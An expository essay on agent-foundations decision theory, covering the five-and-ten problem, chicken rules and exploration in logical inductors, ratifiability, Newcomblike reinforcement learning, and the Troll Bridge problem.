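When P(A) is exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the price of every statement's conditional contract given A to 1, for convenience. They note that the principle that anything follows from a contradiction could justify this choice. The same principle makes spurious proofs possible.

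### How a rich trader keeps the 10 looking worthless

The rich trader that Scott Garrabrant described in 2017, introduced in the first section, relies on such contracts. It keeps the price of contracts on the 10 far too low. The agent compares the two conditional expectations each day, so it keeps taking the 5, and the false bets are never settled. (If the prover takes longer than a day to list the results, the trader can do this only on days that are far enough apart.) A rival who knows that the 10 is worth 10 dollars can buy the underpriced contracts, but those are void too. Because no one can profit from the false price, it doesn't violate the definition of a logical inductor.

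The market can get this wrong even though anyone can prove that taking the 10 brings 10 dollars. The theorems force the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" towards zero, but they also force the price of "the agent takes the 10" towards zero, because the agent never takes it. Suppose the first price is 0.00009 and the second is 0.0001. Both are almost exactly right, yet their ratio gives a 90 per cent chance that the 10 brings nothing. If the remaining 10 per cent is for getting 10 dollars, the 10 looks worth 1 dollar, so the agent takes the 5.

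As readers pointed out, a market designed to keep its prices consistent with every proof it already has would get this example right. But the example stands in for harder problems, in which no proof about the payoff arrives in time and the agent has to generalise from experience. In those problems, only a settled bet would correct the price.

### Exploring by predicting oneself

Garrabrant's repair adds two clauses to the agent. For a small ε, it does the following each day:

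1. If the price of "I take the 5" is below ε, take the 5.
2. If the price of "I take the 10" is below ε, take the 10.
3. Otherwise, compare the two conditional expectations as before.

The agent is still a deterministic program, but the first two clauses make it behave as if it tossed a coin. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the rich trader keeps the 10 looking worthless. The agent then takes the 10 on exactly the days when a share in "I take the 10" costs less than 1 cent. A share priced at half a cent would pay a dollar, so buyers would profit, while a share priced at 2 cents would pay nothing, so sellers would profit. Trading therefore pushes the price towards 1 cent.

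Garrabrant and colleagues proved a general result: if each statement in a series has the form "my price today is below p", the statements' prices converge to p. Traders can react only gradually to a change in price, so there is a price at which they stop trading. That price ends up so close to p that no trader can determine which side of p it is on. A share costing p should pay out with frequency p, so the agent takes the 10 on about one day in a hundred.

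On each of those days, the rich trader's contracts about the 10 come due and it loses nearly a dollar on each. It cannot keep this up for ever, however rich it was at the start. Once the trader can no longer hold the price down, the agent compares the bills correctly and takes the 10, except on days when the first clause makes it take the 5. With ε at 0.01, those exceptions cost the agent about 5 cents a day, averaged over all days.

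The guarantee is that the share of days on which the agent takes the 5 returns to ε or below again and again, which is slightly weaker than "at most one day in a hundred". In between, the agent might take the 5 many times in a row. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a market's estimates can be wrong over long runs like this if their pattern is hard to compute and results come in slowly. If a fast program can determine how each round ended before the next one begins, the average error goes to zero and the frequency stabilizes.

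The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. If it explored on a public schedule, taking the 10 every hundredth day, the rich trader would offer accurate prices on those days and false ones on the other ninety-nine, without ever losing a bet. On an ordinary day, the agent would also be nearly certain that it was about to take the 5, so its expectation for the 10 would again be a ratio of two tiny numbers. If exploration can come on any day, the trader risks its money every time it posts a false price.

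The two clauses achieve this without any hidden source of randomness. The clause for exploring the 10 applies only when the price of "I take the 10" is low. If the market could predict that today was a day for exploring the 10, that price would be close to a dollar and the clause wouldn't apply. Garrabrant has also used the trick on its own, with an agent that goes left if it thinks it has less than an even chance of going left, and right otherwise. This agent goes left about half the time.

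### Four rules from proof to chance

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) sets out four rules that lead from the chicken rule to ordinary random exploration:

- **Rule A:** if you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
- **Rule B:** if your probability of taking an action is zero, take it.
- **Rule C:** if your probability of taking an action is below ε, take it.
- **Rule D:** take each action at random with probability ε.

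B replaces A's proofs with probabilities. The two rules are the same if the agent gives probability zero to everything its logic refutes and positive probability to everything else. An agent that was certain without proof would trigger B but not A. Both rules ensure that the agent can reason about each action without contradiction, and B also prevents division by zero in the conditional expectation.

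Rule C, Garrabrant's clause, treats an improbable action like an impossible one, since the agent has presumably seen too little of it to have a reliable expectation. An agent with sound logic never has to act on rule A, and if its probabilities respect that logic, it never has to act on rule B either. Under rule C, however, it regularly has to take actions that it thinks are bad. When a listener at one of Garrabrant's talks described the clause as something the agent only pretends it will do, Garrabrant replied that the agent really does it, with probability ε.

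In Demski's summary, the chicken rule ensures that the agent's beliefs have a model in which it takes each action, and exploration ensures that its experience includes each action. This seems to me the most important difference in the chain. A consistent model lets an agent reason about an action, but the rich trader's false prices are also consistent, and only experience refutes them.

Rule D gets its randomness from outside the agent, such as from a physical coin, while rule C gets it from the agent's predictions of itself. The rules also differ in when they apply. An agent that already takes both bills often, for reasons it can't predict, never triggers rule C but would still toss the coin under rule D.

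Results about the chicken rule that depend on Löb's theorem need not carry over to rules C and D. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration*, a post that criticises exploration steps, reports that the theorem fails if one replaces "there is a proof of P" with "P has a probability of at least 95 per cent". One reason is that a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q together give a proof of Q, but an agent that is 95 per cent sure of P and 95 per cent sure that P implies Q may be only 90 per cent sure of Q.

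### Exploring less and less

As with the bandit learners, a designer might let the chance of exploring shrink over time. The total amount of exploration must still be infinite, or a rich enough trader could survive all the bets it loses.

An exploration chance of 1/2ⁿ on day n shrinks too fast. The chances add up to 1, so the agent explores only about once. A chance of 1/n also goes to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The agent explores only about 14 times in the first million days, but a trader that posts false prices every day still eventually runs out of money.

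But a trader could post false prices only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On the kth of these days, the chance of exploring is 1/2ᵏ, and these chances add up to 1 again. The trader can expect to lose about once, and if it is rich enough, it can spoil the agent's choice on every later day in this sequence. These days make up a fraction of all days that shrinks toward zero, but the agent's most important decisions might fall on them.

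Garrabrant found a schedule, called density-zero exploration, that closes this gap. It gives every infinite set of days that a fast program can pick out its own series of chances. Let X be such a set, and give it a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. A designer can do this by spreading the weights over programs that provably run in polynomial time. On the kth day in X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the chance of exploring. The total chance on day n is

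sum over all X of p(X) · Xₙ,

where Xₙ is 1/k if n is the kth day in X, and 0 if n is not in X.

Suppose the set of all days has weight 1/2 and the powers of 2 have weight 1/4. On day 1,024, the tenth power of 2, the set of all days adds 1/2 × 1/1,024, or about 0.0005, to the chance of exploring, and the powers of 2 add 1/4 × 1/10, or 0.025. Other sets may add more. Over all the powers of 2, the chances now add up to at least a quarter of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so the trader goes broke. The same holds for every other set of days that a trader could compute in time. The total chance of exploring on any given day still goes to zero over time, because a few sets hold nearly all the weight and each set's contribution shrinks.

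Garrabrant has also explained why it isn't enough for the chance of exploring to go to zero at a quickly computable rate. A trader could compute the chance and wait for days when it had fallen below 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, which would limit its expected losses on those days. Under rule C, a trader can also prevent the agent from exploring on such days by buying shares in the unwanted action to keep its price just above the threshold. These shares turn out to be worthless, but the threshold is so small on the chosen days that the trader's total spending is limited. So no fast program can compute the weighted schedule itself, or the same attack would defeat it.

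### When results arrive late

A schedule sets only the probability of exploring, so we still have to show that the agent explores infinitely often. The natural argument uses another trader. Suppose the price of "the agent explores" is about 1/k on the kth day of some infinite set of days, but the agent eventually stops exploring. A trader could sell one share on each of those days and, once exploration stopped, would never have to pay out again. Its income would be about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and a logical inductor doesn't allow that.

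This argument can break down if the trader has to wait a long time to learn whether the agent explored. If the trader keeps selling in the meantime, its possible losses grow without limit, because each share might cost it a dollar, so it does not count as exploiting the market. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may miss most of the days. For example, if it can sell only on the first, second, fourth and eighth days of the set, and so on, its income is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 2 dollars. A fixed ε avoids the problem because the trader earns about ε on every sale, however long it waits between sales.

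The researcher who raised this difficulty later found that a modest assumption removes it, namely that each delay has a known limit that doesn't take too long to compute. A trader can then choose days so far apart that each result arrives before the next sale. A fast program can pick out these days, so they form a set with its own weight and its own series of chances. The kth sale again brings in an amount proportional to 1/k, so the trader's income is unlimited. The argument fails for problems with no known limit on how long results may take.

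### Rare actions and poor estimates

The less often an agent explores, the less it can trust its beliefs about the actions it explores. Kosoy proves a version of this for algorithms that answer hard questions as well as any polynomial-time algorithm can, up to a small error. Suppose one such algorithm estimates whether a condition L holds, and another estimates a quantity that equals f when L holds and zero otherwise. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives a good estimate of f given L, as in the ratio formula. But the theorem's error bound is multiplied by 1/P(L), so it grows as L becomes less likely.

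Let f be a payoff between 0 and 1, and suppose the original error allowance is 0.001. If the agent takes the action half the time, the allowance for the conditional estimate is 0.002. If it takes the action once in a hundred rounds, the allowance is 0.1, and at once in a thousand it is 1, which permits any estimate between 0 and 1. *Musings on Exploration* uses this theorem to argue that the trouble with untaken actions extends to events of small positive probability. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and a particular estimate may be much more accurate, but the rich trader's prices of 0.0001 and 0.00009 show that the error can be this large.

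This counts in favour of rule C over rule B. Any positive probability makes the ratio defined, but a floor of ε also limits how much the ratio can magnify an error. It also counts against density-zero exploration, because the market's accuracy has to improve faster than the floor falls. The argument about the trader's money shows that false prices eventually fail, but not when. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees come with poor bounds on convergence time.

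A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* is more hopeful about where the evidence comes from. In this theory, the agent on day n can learn from all the earlier agents, which ran the same kind of program with less computing power, so similar but simpler agents did most of the exploration it learns from. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ that faces the five-and-ten problem, and see what it gets for taking each bill. The larger agent could then choose well even if it faced the problem only once.

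The post's author replied that this would not make an agent explore any less, because the standard design requires exploration to continue forever. Both points seem right to me. Simpler agents can supply the evidence that a one-shot choice lacks, but each new agent still runs a small risk of taking the action it thinks is worse, which matters most when a mistake is irreversible. The simpler agents' results must also hold for the larger agent. They do in the five-and-ten problem, since a 10-dollar bill is worth the same whatever the agent's size.

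## Does a random action show what a deliberate one would bring about?

A 10-dollar bill is also worth the same whether an agent takes it on purpose or at random. Many other outcomes depend on why the agent acts, or on whether anyone expected it to. The main objection to exploration starts from this fact:

1. Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably.
2. To choose well, the agent needs to know what would happen if the action were its settled choice.
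3. If others predict the agent and respond to their predictions, these results can differ.

Exploration can therefore give the agent accurate data about an action and still lead it to the worse choice.

### Damaged circuits and honest guards

Demski and Garrabrant give another version of the cosmic-ray example from the first section. Their agent almost always takes the left path. It expects harm if it takes the right path, because it would do so only if its circuits were damaged.

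Exploration solves this problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent right once in a hundred trips, and a cosmic ray does so once in a billion. Undamaged agents then make nearly all the trips to the right, and their experience shows what the path is like.

In Demski and Garrabrant's other example, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who would not steal even if no one would notice. Suppose the job pays 1,000 dollars a week and the guard could steal something worth 200 dollars. A random theft is hard to predict, and the interviewer may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. The agent then records 1,200 dollars for weeks with a theft and 1,000 for honest weeks. But if it learned a policy of stealing from these records, the interviewer would detect this and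 not hire it.

On the path, random choice helps because it replaces a harmful cause of going right with a harmless one. In the guard's case, changing the cause is misleading, because the interviewer cares whether the guard is disposed to steal, and a coin toss doesn't show that.

### A reward for being predicted to take the 5

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* turns the objection into a version of the five-and-ten problem. The agent keeps whichever bill it takes and also gets a much larger reward for being predicted to take the 5. Let this bonus be 100 dollars times the probability that the predictor gives to the 5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. If the agent takes the bill it does not prefer on one day in a hundred, it gets the following amounts:

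| Settled choice | Taking the 5 brings | Taking the 10 brings |
|---|---|---|
| **The 5** | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| **The 10** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The prediction is the same whether or not the agent explores that day, so exploring only lets the agent compare amounts within a row. The 10 is worth 5 dollars more in both rows, so the agent settles on it and averages 10.95 dollars a day, although it would average 104.05 if it settled on the 5. More exploration would only confirm the 5-dollar advantage.

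The agent doesn't learn from the collapse in its income when it switches to the 10, because it treats the bonus as a fact about the day that its choice doesn't affect. The prediction comes from the same market prices that the agent uses, so the agent knows the bonus before it acts and only asks which bill brings more given that bonus.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. With the payoffs from the first section, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent cooperates on 99 rounds out of 100, the imitator does too. Cooperating then brings 1.98 on average and a random defection brings 2.98, because the imitator did not predict it. If the agent usually defects, the figures are 0.02 and 1.02. Defecting brings 1 more in either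 case, so the agent learns to defect. The imitator follows, and the agent's payoff falls from about 2 to about 1.

### What ordinary learners can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the problem for standard learning algorithms. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, rewards and new states depend on the current state and the action. In the paper's Newcomblike decision processes, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

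In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of any random choice the agent makes. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and the transparent box always holds 5. If the agent takes one box with probability x, it earns 10x on average when it takes one box and 10x + 5 when it takes both. Taking both earns 5 more for any given x, but the agent's overall average is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to always take one box.

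Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the value of each action, as Q-learning does, and choose the action with the highest estimate more and more reliably. They prove that if such a learner keeps exploring forever and its policy settles down, every action the final policy takes must be a best action, given that the policy is in force. They call such a policy strongly ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of the 10 earned by taking one.

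If the learner may stop exploring, a weaker condition applies: the actions that the final policy does take must be equally good. A policy with only one action passes automatically, so the learner could settle on one box. Endless exploration, which guarantees success in ordinary problems, is thus what rules out the best policy here. (A learner that stops exploring can of course also settle on a bad action.)

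The learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts his policy, and the man dies if they are in the same city. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. An epsilon-greedy learner always favours one city, so it cannot settle on this policy.

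A softmax learner, which picks actions more often the higher their estimated values, can learn to mix. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant of Death in Damascus in which Aleppo is the better place to meet Death. It reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as its choices became less random slowly enough. But they constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy, because its experience pushes it away from the only ratifiable one.

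The theorem about ratifiable policies does not apply to learners that never settle on a policy, and these can do surprisingly well in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner keeps an average for each action, explores on one round in a hundred, and has long taken one box, averaging 9.9. When it first takes both boxes at random, it almost certainly gets 15, so it switches to taking both. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty. The learner gets 5 twice, which lowers its average for taking both boxes from 15 to 10 and then to 8.3, so it returns to taking one box. From then on, each random try at both boxes leads to about one deliberate try, which lowers the average for both boxes again. The learner takes one box on about 98 per cent of rounds.

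This learner does better than Garrabrant's agent because it doesn't see the prediction. It therefore combines the results of random and deliberate two-boxing, and learns from the deliberate tries what two-boxing brings as a settled choice. But its success depends on where it starts. A learner that begins by taking both boxes gets 5, almost always finds the opaque box empty when it explores, and usually keeps taking both.

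### Deciding on one act and doing another

Bell and colleagues take the idea of ratifiability from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Jeffrey wanted evidential decision theory to recommend taking both boxes without relying on any notion of cause. His advice was to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". The agent supposes that it has finally decided on an act, then uses the beliefs it would have at that point to compare doing that act with doing something else. The decision is ratifiable if, by those beliefs, the chosen act is at least as good as the alternatives.

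This comparison needs a small chance that the agent decides on one act and does another. That chance serves as a tremble, because without it the value of the other act would again be 0/0.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, works through Jeffrey's example of two prisoners who think alike. If both confess, each gets 4 years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets 1. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose one prisoner has decided to confess. Her partner has almost certainly decided the same, so she can expect 4 years if she confesses and 10 if she slips and stays silent. Her decision is therefore ratifiable. If she has instead decided to stay silent, she can expect 1 year if she does so and none if she slips and confesses, so that decision is not ratifiable. Under Jeffrey's test she should confess, just as the agent learned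 from random exploration to defect against its imitator.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the result depends on what causes the slips. Suppose that whatever makes one prisoner slip is likely to make the other slip in the same way. If a prisoner has decided to confess but stays silent, he then expects the other to stay silent too, so he expects 1 year in prison instead of 4. In this case, silence is ratifiable and confessing is not. Jeffrey had defended ratifiability in 1981 as a way to get the causal answer, but by 1983 he accepted that it did not always do so.

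Sobel finds van Fraassen's version implausible for people. A stroke might stop one prisoner from confessing, but it is unlikely to strike both at once. Correlated slips are much easier to arrange for copies of a program. If both copies use the same pseudorandom number generator with the same seed, they deviate together, as the twins in the first section could, and learn to cooperate. With different seeds, both learn to defect. The designer's choice of seeds would therefore determine which answer the copies learn to a question about rational choice that has been disputed since 1969.

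Sobel's own counterexample involves a moviegoer who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, the screen flashes a message too briefly for her to notice, and she thinks such messages influence her. If she decided to stay in her seat but found herself going to the lobby anyway, that would be strong evidence that the message had flashed and that there was popcorn, so her decision to stay isn't ratifiable. A decision to go is ratifiable, because whatever might then stop her, such as a stroke, has nothing to do with popcorn. Yet staying is plainly the sensible choice. A coin toss would be a better guide than these slips, because it could send her to the lobby whether or not the message had flashed, and she would usually find no popcorn there.

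Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that does not require any slips. Let K range over the possible states of the world that the agent can't influence, such as what is in the box. The value of doing B, with the beliefs that go with choosing A, is

U(B given A) = sum over all K of P(K given A) × V(B and K),

where V is the value of the outcome. An act A is ratifiable if U(A given A) is at least as high as U(B given A) for every alternative B. The formula never divides by the probability of B.

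The objection to exploration is that when the agent's settled choice is A and a coin toss makes it do B, the result is a sample of U(B given A), not U(B given B). In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, U(both boxes given one box) is 15 and U(one box given one box) is 10, so taking both looks better. To find the best settled choice, the agent would have to compare that 10 with U(both boxes given both boxes), which is 5.

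Skyrms points out that using this definition requires judging which states the agent can't influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to avoid such causal judgements. Skyrms also notes that there is still "ample room" for misleading correlations if the chosen act's probability stays below 1, so a small probability of doing something else doesn't remove them.

### Is the effect of the act alone enough?

Causal decision theorists can reply that exploration measures what they care about, since they want to know only what the act itself brings about. *Musings on Exploration* likens exploration to a randomised controlled trial, in which treatment is assigned by chance so that a difference in results can be attributed to the treatment. On this view, the bonus in Garrabrant's problem rewards the agent for being predictable in a certain way, and taking the 5 today does not cause the agent to receive it.

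Causal decision theorists can also accept that an agent benefits from being disposed to take only one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate that disposition before the prediction, but still irrational to take only one box once the boxes are in place.

This is a consistent answer for a single choice, but it is less convincing for an agent that learns over many rounds, because its policy today may cause others' predictions tomorrow. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The trial may well favour careful driving, because fewer accidents outweigh longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, other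 drivers may cut them off and refuse to give way. Journeys then become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

These are ordinary causal effects of adopting the policy, and the daily trial does not measure them. A causal decision theorist running the car company would want to know about them before choosing a policy for the whole fleet. The guard's job loss is the same kind of effect. So the reply works for Newcomb's problem as a one-time puzzle, but not for many of the practical cases that resemble it.

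### Predictors that foresee the random action

The objection also fails if the predictor can tell when the agent will explore. In Garrabrant's problem, a perfect predictor would pay the full bonus on days when the agent takes the $5 at random and nothing on days when it takes the $10 at random. The agent would get $105 when it takes the $5 and only $10 when it takes the $10, so it would learn to take the $5.

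Much less foresight would be enough to remove the advantage of the 10. Suppose the predictor foresees a fraction f of the random actions and predicts the agent's settled choice in all other cases. An agent that has settled on the 5 gets 105 dollars on ordinary days. When it takes the 10 at random, it gets 10 + 100(1 − f) dollars on average, which is more than 105 only if f is below 0.05. Foreseeing one random action in twenty is enough because the bonus is so much larger than the difference between the bills.

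In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, however the agent arrives at it. Bell and colleagues note that this makes it an ordinary learning problem, in which rewards don't depend on the policy. An agent that explores then learns that taking one box brings far more. This may help to explain why an earlier experiment looked more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) trained SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma with an exploration rate of 0.1, and it learned to choose the actions with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because these can at least act pseudorandomly, and someone who reads their source code can work out the probabilities.

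An agent cannot assume that others will foresee when it explores. Exploration must be unpredictable to the agent itself (see the previous section), so a predictor can foresee it only if it knows something the agent does not. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* mentions Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent can work out what a weaker predictor will do. Exploration fails there because the predictor cannot tell when the agent explores. As an agent becomes more capable, more of the predictors around it will be too weak to foresee its exploration.

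Another of Garrabrant's problems remains even if the predictor foresees every random action. The agent sees the result of a coin toss that the predictor can't see. On heads, the agent gets a bonus of, say, 100 dollars if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 dollars on tails. On tails, there is no bonus. The best plan is to take the 10 dollars on heads, for a total of 110, and the 5 on tails, which averages 57.50. But whenever the agent explores on tails, it gets more by taking the 10 than the 5. On heads, the bonus depends only on what the agent would have done on tails, so taking the 10 again brings 5 dollars more. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 every time and averages 10 dollars.

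Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone who has no secret may still gain by refusing to answer certain questions, because her refusal will give nothing away when she does have one. Refusing puts her at a disadvantage when she has nothing to hide and helps her on other occasions, so she cannot learn that the habit is worthwhile by trying out single actions.

### Exploring openly, and exploring whole policies

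If the problem is that nobody expects the random action, the agent could let others know about it in advance. Abram Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers an agent that explores on a schedule others can easily predict. In Newcomb's problem, this agent would find the opaque box full on days when it was scheduled to take one box.

Demski sees two difficulties. If the agent can predict its own exploration, then, as with the public schedule in the previous section, its expectations for the other actions can be undefined or false. And in a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who knows that the agent is about to cooperate can defect, so the agent learns that cooperating leads to a bad outcome.

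Demski suggests exploring policies instead of single actions to deal with exploitation. His example is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. With the payoffs used above, an opponent that cooperates with probability c earns 1 + 2d − c on average against an agent that cooperates with probability d. The opponent would do best to defect if d were fixed, but NicerBot sets d to c + ε, so the opponent earns 1 + c + 2ε and does best to cooperate almost always. If the agent visibly tries out NicerBot occasionally, opponents who understand this will cooperate on those rounds, and the agent can learn to be NicerBot permanently.

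Not every opponent would respond this way. Agents that use logical inductors and learn from random exploration treat d as fixed and defect. A shrewder opponent might defect on purpose and cooperate only when the agent tries a more generous policy, to teach it to be more generous.

Exploring policies also helps with problems that no single action solves. In Death in Damascus, the agent can openly adopt the policy of tossing a coin, so that Death knows its policy but not its destination. In the problem with the hidden coin toss, the agent can try the policy "the 10 on heads, the 5 on tails" as a whole and find that it brings 57.50 dollars on average. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to policies instead of actions. These learners usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

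The main drawback is the number of policies to try. An agent with two actions in each of 20 situations has more than a million deterministic policies, and each trial must last long enough for others to notice and respond. Suppose the predictor in Garrabrant's problem bases its forecast on the agent's last 100 choices, and an agent that has always taken the 5 dollars tries a policy of taking the 10. It gets 110 dollars on the first day and a dollar less each day after that. Over ten days it averages 105.50, slightly more than the 105 it earned before, so a ten-day trial makes the wrong policy look better. Over 100 days it averages 60.50. When it goes back to taking the 5 dollars, the bonus takes another 100 days to recover, and a careless learner would blame the lower earnings in that period on taking the 5.

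Another approach is to change how the learner represents its uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem to compare ordinary learners with infra-Bayesian ones, which consider a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. The paper argues that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately represents the problem's causal structure.

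Demski proposes a two-stage decision for the agent that can predict its own exploration. The agent first runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy, with ordinary random exploration. The early market can't predict this exploration, but other agents that compute for longer can. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the chosen policy to the better-informed prices.

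*An environment for studying counterfactuals* objects that the later stages of the inductor know which actions the agent won't take, so the original problem returns. This is a serious difficulty if the later market has to compare actions again, but less serious if it only supplies the facts that the chosen policy needs. The early market must still choose that policy well, and a logical inductor's early prices can be nonsense, so the agent shouldn't choose too early. But if it chooses too late, other agents can no longer predict what it will do. Demski wants the agent to choose as soon as it can make a sensible choice, but admits that it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean.

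## What happens when the environment punishes the random action?

Predictors in Newcomblike problems respond to what they expect an agent to do. An environment can also respond to why the agent does it, for example by punishing an action only when a chicken rule or an exploration step caused it.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein described a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which taking the 5 always brings 5 dollars. Taking the 10 brings nothing if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take it, and 10 dollars otherwise.

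Modal UDT, the agent that searches for proofs from the best outcome down, takes the 5, even though the exception never affects an agent that takes the 10. Arithmetic proves only true statements, so if it proves that an agent leaves the 10, the agent leaves it. Any agent that takes the 10 therefore gets 10 dollars, including a one-line program that takes it without any reasoning.

### Why modal UDT leaves the 10

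A model of arithmetic is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold, and a statement is provable exactly when it is true in every model. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. In some other models, the statement "arithmetic is inconsistent" is true. These models contain numbers larger than all the ordinary ones, and such a number can encode a "proof" that nobody could write down.

Modal UDT can therefore prove "if I take the 10, I get nothing" exactly when it gets nothing in every model in which it takes the 10. Its implicit chicken rule guarantees that it takes the 10 in at least one model. But if the agent really takes the 5, it takes the 10 only in models that contain a "proof" that it doesn't, because the rule fires in those models. In Fallenstein's problem, these are also the models in which the 10 is worthless.

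Löb's theorem gives the same result without using models. Suppose there is a proof that taking the 10 brings nothing, and suppose the agent takes the 10. The agent can always prove that the 5 brings 5 dollars, so it must have found a proof that the 10 brings at least as much. The two proofs about the 10 are compatible only if the agent leaves it, so together they prove that the agent leaves it. That proof triggers the exception, and the 10 brings nothing. So if there is a proof that taking the 10 brings nothing, then taking it does bring nothing, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

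An agent with stronger axioms escapes this particular problem, but one can write a version of it for those axioms too. For any agent, one can design a problem that pays it less for whatever it chooses, so the lost 5 dollars did not in itself trouble Fallenstein. The concern was that modal UDT gets no warning. If a problem rewards one action when arithmetic is consistent and the other when it isn't, modal UDT can't prove a payoff for either action, which at least shows that the method has no basis for choosing. Here it proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the payoff it proves for taking the 10 is wrong.

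### The troll and the proof searcher

Sam Eisenstat found a similar example, which *Troll Bridge* retells as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10. A troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason".

For an agent that acts on proofs, a dumb reason is unsound logic, so the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. Let the agent cross only if it can prove that crossing brings 10. Arithmetic can then reason as follows:

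1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then there is a proof that crossing brings 10.
2. Arithmetic can reproduce the agent's search, so it also proves that the agent crosses and gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So arithmetic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

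The agent thus proves that crossing brings −10, so it doesn't cross. Demski does not blame it for this, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would explode looks wrong. It should be unsure, yet it reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat's own version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, was instead directed at Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could identify real counterfactuals. According to the conjecture, if "A implies B" has a short proof and "A implies not B" has only much longer ones, then B would happen if A were true. Eisenstat limits the agent to proofs of length n. The argument that crossing is disastrous then has a length proportional to log n, while any proof that crossing is safe must be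 longer than n, or the agent would have found it and crossed. The conjecture therefore implies that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed.

Eisenstat traces the mistake to the step from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the crossing, so this step infers a cause from its effect. The inference is valid, but that isn't how people work out what an action would bring about. In a causal model, one cuts the links between an action and its causes before changing the action, and Eisenstat notes that nobody has a good equivalent of this cut for logical statements.

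### An agent that could weigh the risk

Demski's second version shows that even an agent that reasons with probabilities won't act without a guarantee that its logic is sound, though judging that it probably is should be enough.

This agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. If P(cross) = 0, a chicken clause makes it cross, and if P(stay) = 0, a matching clause makes it stay. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the chicken clause makes the agent cross.

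Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and let □X mean that X has a proof.

1. Suppose □X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since X has a proof, the agent gives probability zero to crossing and getting anything other than −10.
3. If P(cross) were positive, the agent would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and it would stay. So P(cross) = 0, and the chicken clause made it cross.
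4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Without the supposition that the agent crosses, steps 2 to 4 establish X. So □X → X.
6. The agent's logic can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent is now certain that crossing brings −10. If its logic is sound, the chicken clause never fires, and the agent never crosses.

The size of the loss hardly matters. Suppose the payoff from the explosion is −0.000001 instead of −10. An agent that gave probability p to being blown up would expect 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p from crossing, which is positive unless p is above about 99.99999 per cent. But the proof works for any negative payoff, so the agent still stays, giving up 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001. It never weighs the chance that its logic is unsound, because it has proved that crossing leads to the explosion.

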